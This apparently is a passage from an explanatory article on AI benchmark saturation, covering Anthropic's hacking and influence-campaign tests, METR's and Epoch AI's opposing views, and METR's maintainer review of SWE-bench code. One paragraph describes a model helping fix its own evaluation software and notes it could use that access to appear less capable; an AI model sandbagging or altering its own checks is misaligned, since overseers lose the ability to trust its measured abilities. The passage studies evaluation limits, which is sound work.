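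The same problem has since appeared in tests for other kinds of risk. Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without its usual safety training could run online influence campaigns. That version scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic noted that the test "appears saturated".

### Tests of hacking ability

Anthropic reported in the Opus 4.6 card that the model had saturated all of its current cybersecurity tests. The model solved nearly 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but only 66% of CyberGym, so CyberGym was not saturated in the usual sense of a score near the ceiling.

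The Cybench score counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 30 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt at every challenge would solve about 96% of them (1 − 0.9^30), and a model with a 50% chance would solve practically all of them. Allowing many attempts makes sense for judging danger, since a hacker can also keep trying, but it makes a test saturate early and hides large differences in reliability.

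In spring 2026, saturated benchmarks made OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview look similar, although Mythos Preview was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI found that scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were close to the maximum. The difference became clear later, on newer benchmarks that were not yet saturated. Some of the confusion also arose because a few early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5.

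The security company Armadin uses AI to simulate attacks on its customers. David Slater, a co-founder, told Axios that Armadin's agents beat every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests "useless" (cited in Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). Armadin benefits if customers believe this, but Anthropic's experience was similar. Meanwhile, the US government had given federal agencies until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing leading models.

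Governments may be able to write harder tests because they can use secret material. But a classified test would still saturate if models became good enough, and outside researchers would find it harder to notice.

### The pessimistic view

In early 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, argued that the world was running out of benchmarks that could show an upper limit on AI ability. The researcher forecast that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. Developers could pay for harder benchmarks, but the cost of long tasks keeps rising, and models may solve them before the benchmark is finished.

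The researcher considered three alternatives and had doubts about each. The first was controlled studies, which measure how much better people do with a model's help. These are hard to organise and can take months, by which time developers may have released a stronger model.

Results can also be hard to compare. Anthropic asked experts to write a laboratory procedure for reconstructing a virus. Those who used Opus 4.6 scored 0.52 on average, while an earlier group who used Opus 4.5 scored 0.61. But the earlier group had four days and the Opus 4.6 group had three, so Opus 4.5 may not have been more helpful.

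But this study could still support a safety claim when many automated tests couldn't. The Opus 4.6 group made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18, and Anthropic's threshold for concern was fewer than 1.8. An extra day would have changed the conclusion only if it had let the group avoid almost three quarters of those errors.

The second alternative is to ask experts for forecasts or opinions. Outside experts may not know enough about the newest models, and the public may not trust a developer's survey of its own staff. METR's criticisms of the Opus 4.6 survey support this doubt, although a larger survey with more precise answers would avoid some of them.

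A third option is an outside audit, in which an auditor with access to a company's internal information could publish a summary of a model's abilities and risks. The public would have to trust the auditor, and few such audits exist. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which provides some experience for judging this approach.

That experience is mixed. While reviewing the research-automation claims, METR found the respondent who had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic was expected to correct its report as a result. But the review formally began in March, and METR delivered its final versions at the end of April, more than two months after Opus 4.6 came out. By then Mythos Preview existed, and the review didn't cover it. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though Anthropic didn't use it or remove anything.

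The researcher's deeper worry is that no method can keep giving reassuring results indefinitely. If models do become dangerous, an accurate test will show it, but better measurement can't determine what to do about the danger.

By December 2026 the forecast looked plausible but was not yet certain. Anthropic had already stopped using one set of tests as evidence, and its tests of hacking and influence campaigns had saturated. But METR's researchers judged none of the AI-designed evaluations in their November tests to be useful, so some difficult, human-graded work could still show a limit to what AI can do. The forecast also doesn't cover any benchmarks people make in 2027.

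METR may end up measuring something other than time horizons. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* who is familiar with METR's work thought it might soon be able to tell whether AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether a model's time horizon exceeds 200 hours. For some safety decisions, knowing the effect on productivity would be more useful.

### The optimistic view

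Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI accept that benchmarks are becoming more expensive but don't think this makes them impractical. Adamczewski expects spending on tests to rise with the stakes. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham suggested comparing the cost of benchmarks with AI companies' revenue, next to which even a budget of millions of dollars looks small.

This answers the complaint about cost for now. But by the earlier estimate, the cost of a useful question grows about tenfold a year. A fixed share of revenue would keep up only if revenue grew just as fast, which no industry can sustain for long.

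Burnham also pointed out that sudden jumps in AI ability have made benchmarks look doomed before. Around the time of GPT-4, models mastered many simple language tasks, and later the first reasoning models saturated several mathematics benchmarks. Each time, researchers found harder things to test. He argued that they still can, because any useful task that a current model fails after half a day of effort could become part of a new benchmark.

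Pessimists also worry that benchmarks take months to build. Burnham's early trial versions would limit wasted work, and Adamczewski expects AI to help with the steps that more staff can't speed up.

Using AI to build tests creates a new risk for safety testing. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software for the model's own evaluations and to analyse the results. A model with harmful goals could use such access to make itself look less capable. Anthropic found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6 but warned that hurried staff might accept changes they don't fully understand.

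Burnham claims that a benchmark can be valuable even if models saturate it on release. People may have had only a vague impression that models had improved, and the test shows them that models can already do a specific kind of work, perhaps a year sooner than they expected.

This is true, but it doesn't address the pessimists' main concern. To claim that a model is safe, people need evidence that its abilities stay below some limit, and a perfect score shows only the minimum it can do. Burnham said that people can use benchmarks to answer a shrinking share of their questions about AI, even as they learn more from benchmarks in total. They may no longer be able to use benchmarks to tell whether a model is too weak to be dangerous.

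Much of the disagreement is therefore about which use of benchmarks matters most. The optimists have the stronger case when benchmarks are used to track progress or choose a model, since new tests have so far kept appearing. The pessimists are more convincing about safety claims, because a dangerous model could be released during even a few months without a working test.

### What a high score shows

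High scores can also mislead, because a benchmark may be easier than the work it represents. In March 2026, METR tested whether code that passes SWE-bench Verified would be good enough for the projects it was written for.

METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers decided whether to accept each change or ask for more work, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

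Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human changes to review. The projects had accepted every one of these changes years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model whose changes were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

The models passed the automatic tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%. The maintainers accepted about 21% of all attempts, or about 31% after the adjustment, which divides the rate by 0.68. They therefore rejected about 63% of the changes that had passed the tests, or about 45% after the adjustment, which METR summarised as roughly half.

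Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't fix the bug, even though they had passed the tests.

METR cautioned that the result doesn't show a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would make the models look worse by comparison.

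The study also found that acceptance by maintainers was rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. This evidence is much weaker, because the difference was only marginally significant and mostly disappeared when METR included only models that were the best of their time. Maintainers may also accept newer models' work more often.

A test that overstates how useful a model is may also overstate how dangerous it is. Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's research tests but failed tasks that new researchers find easy. A saturated safety test is therefore a reason to examine the model more closely, but it doesn't prove that the model has crossed the threshold.

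Adamczewski admits to making this kind of mistake about GPQA. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer half of such questions correctly, he would have predicted a much larger effect on the economy than there was. Burnham recommends reading a high GPQA score more narrowly, as showing that a model can answer self-contained science questions of that kind, and judging separately how much this would help a working scientist.

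The same applies to benchmarks based on paid work. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from 44 occupations, and Burnham described it as close to saturated. But each task comes with the documents it needs and requires a finished file, while most jobs also involve finding out what is needed and from whom. He said models were not even close to matching people on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects that often require images or other media.
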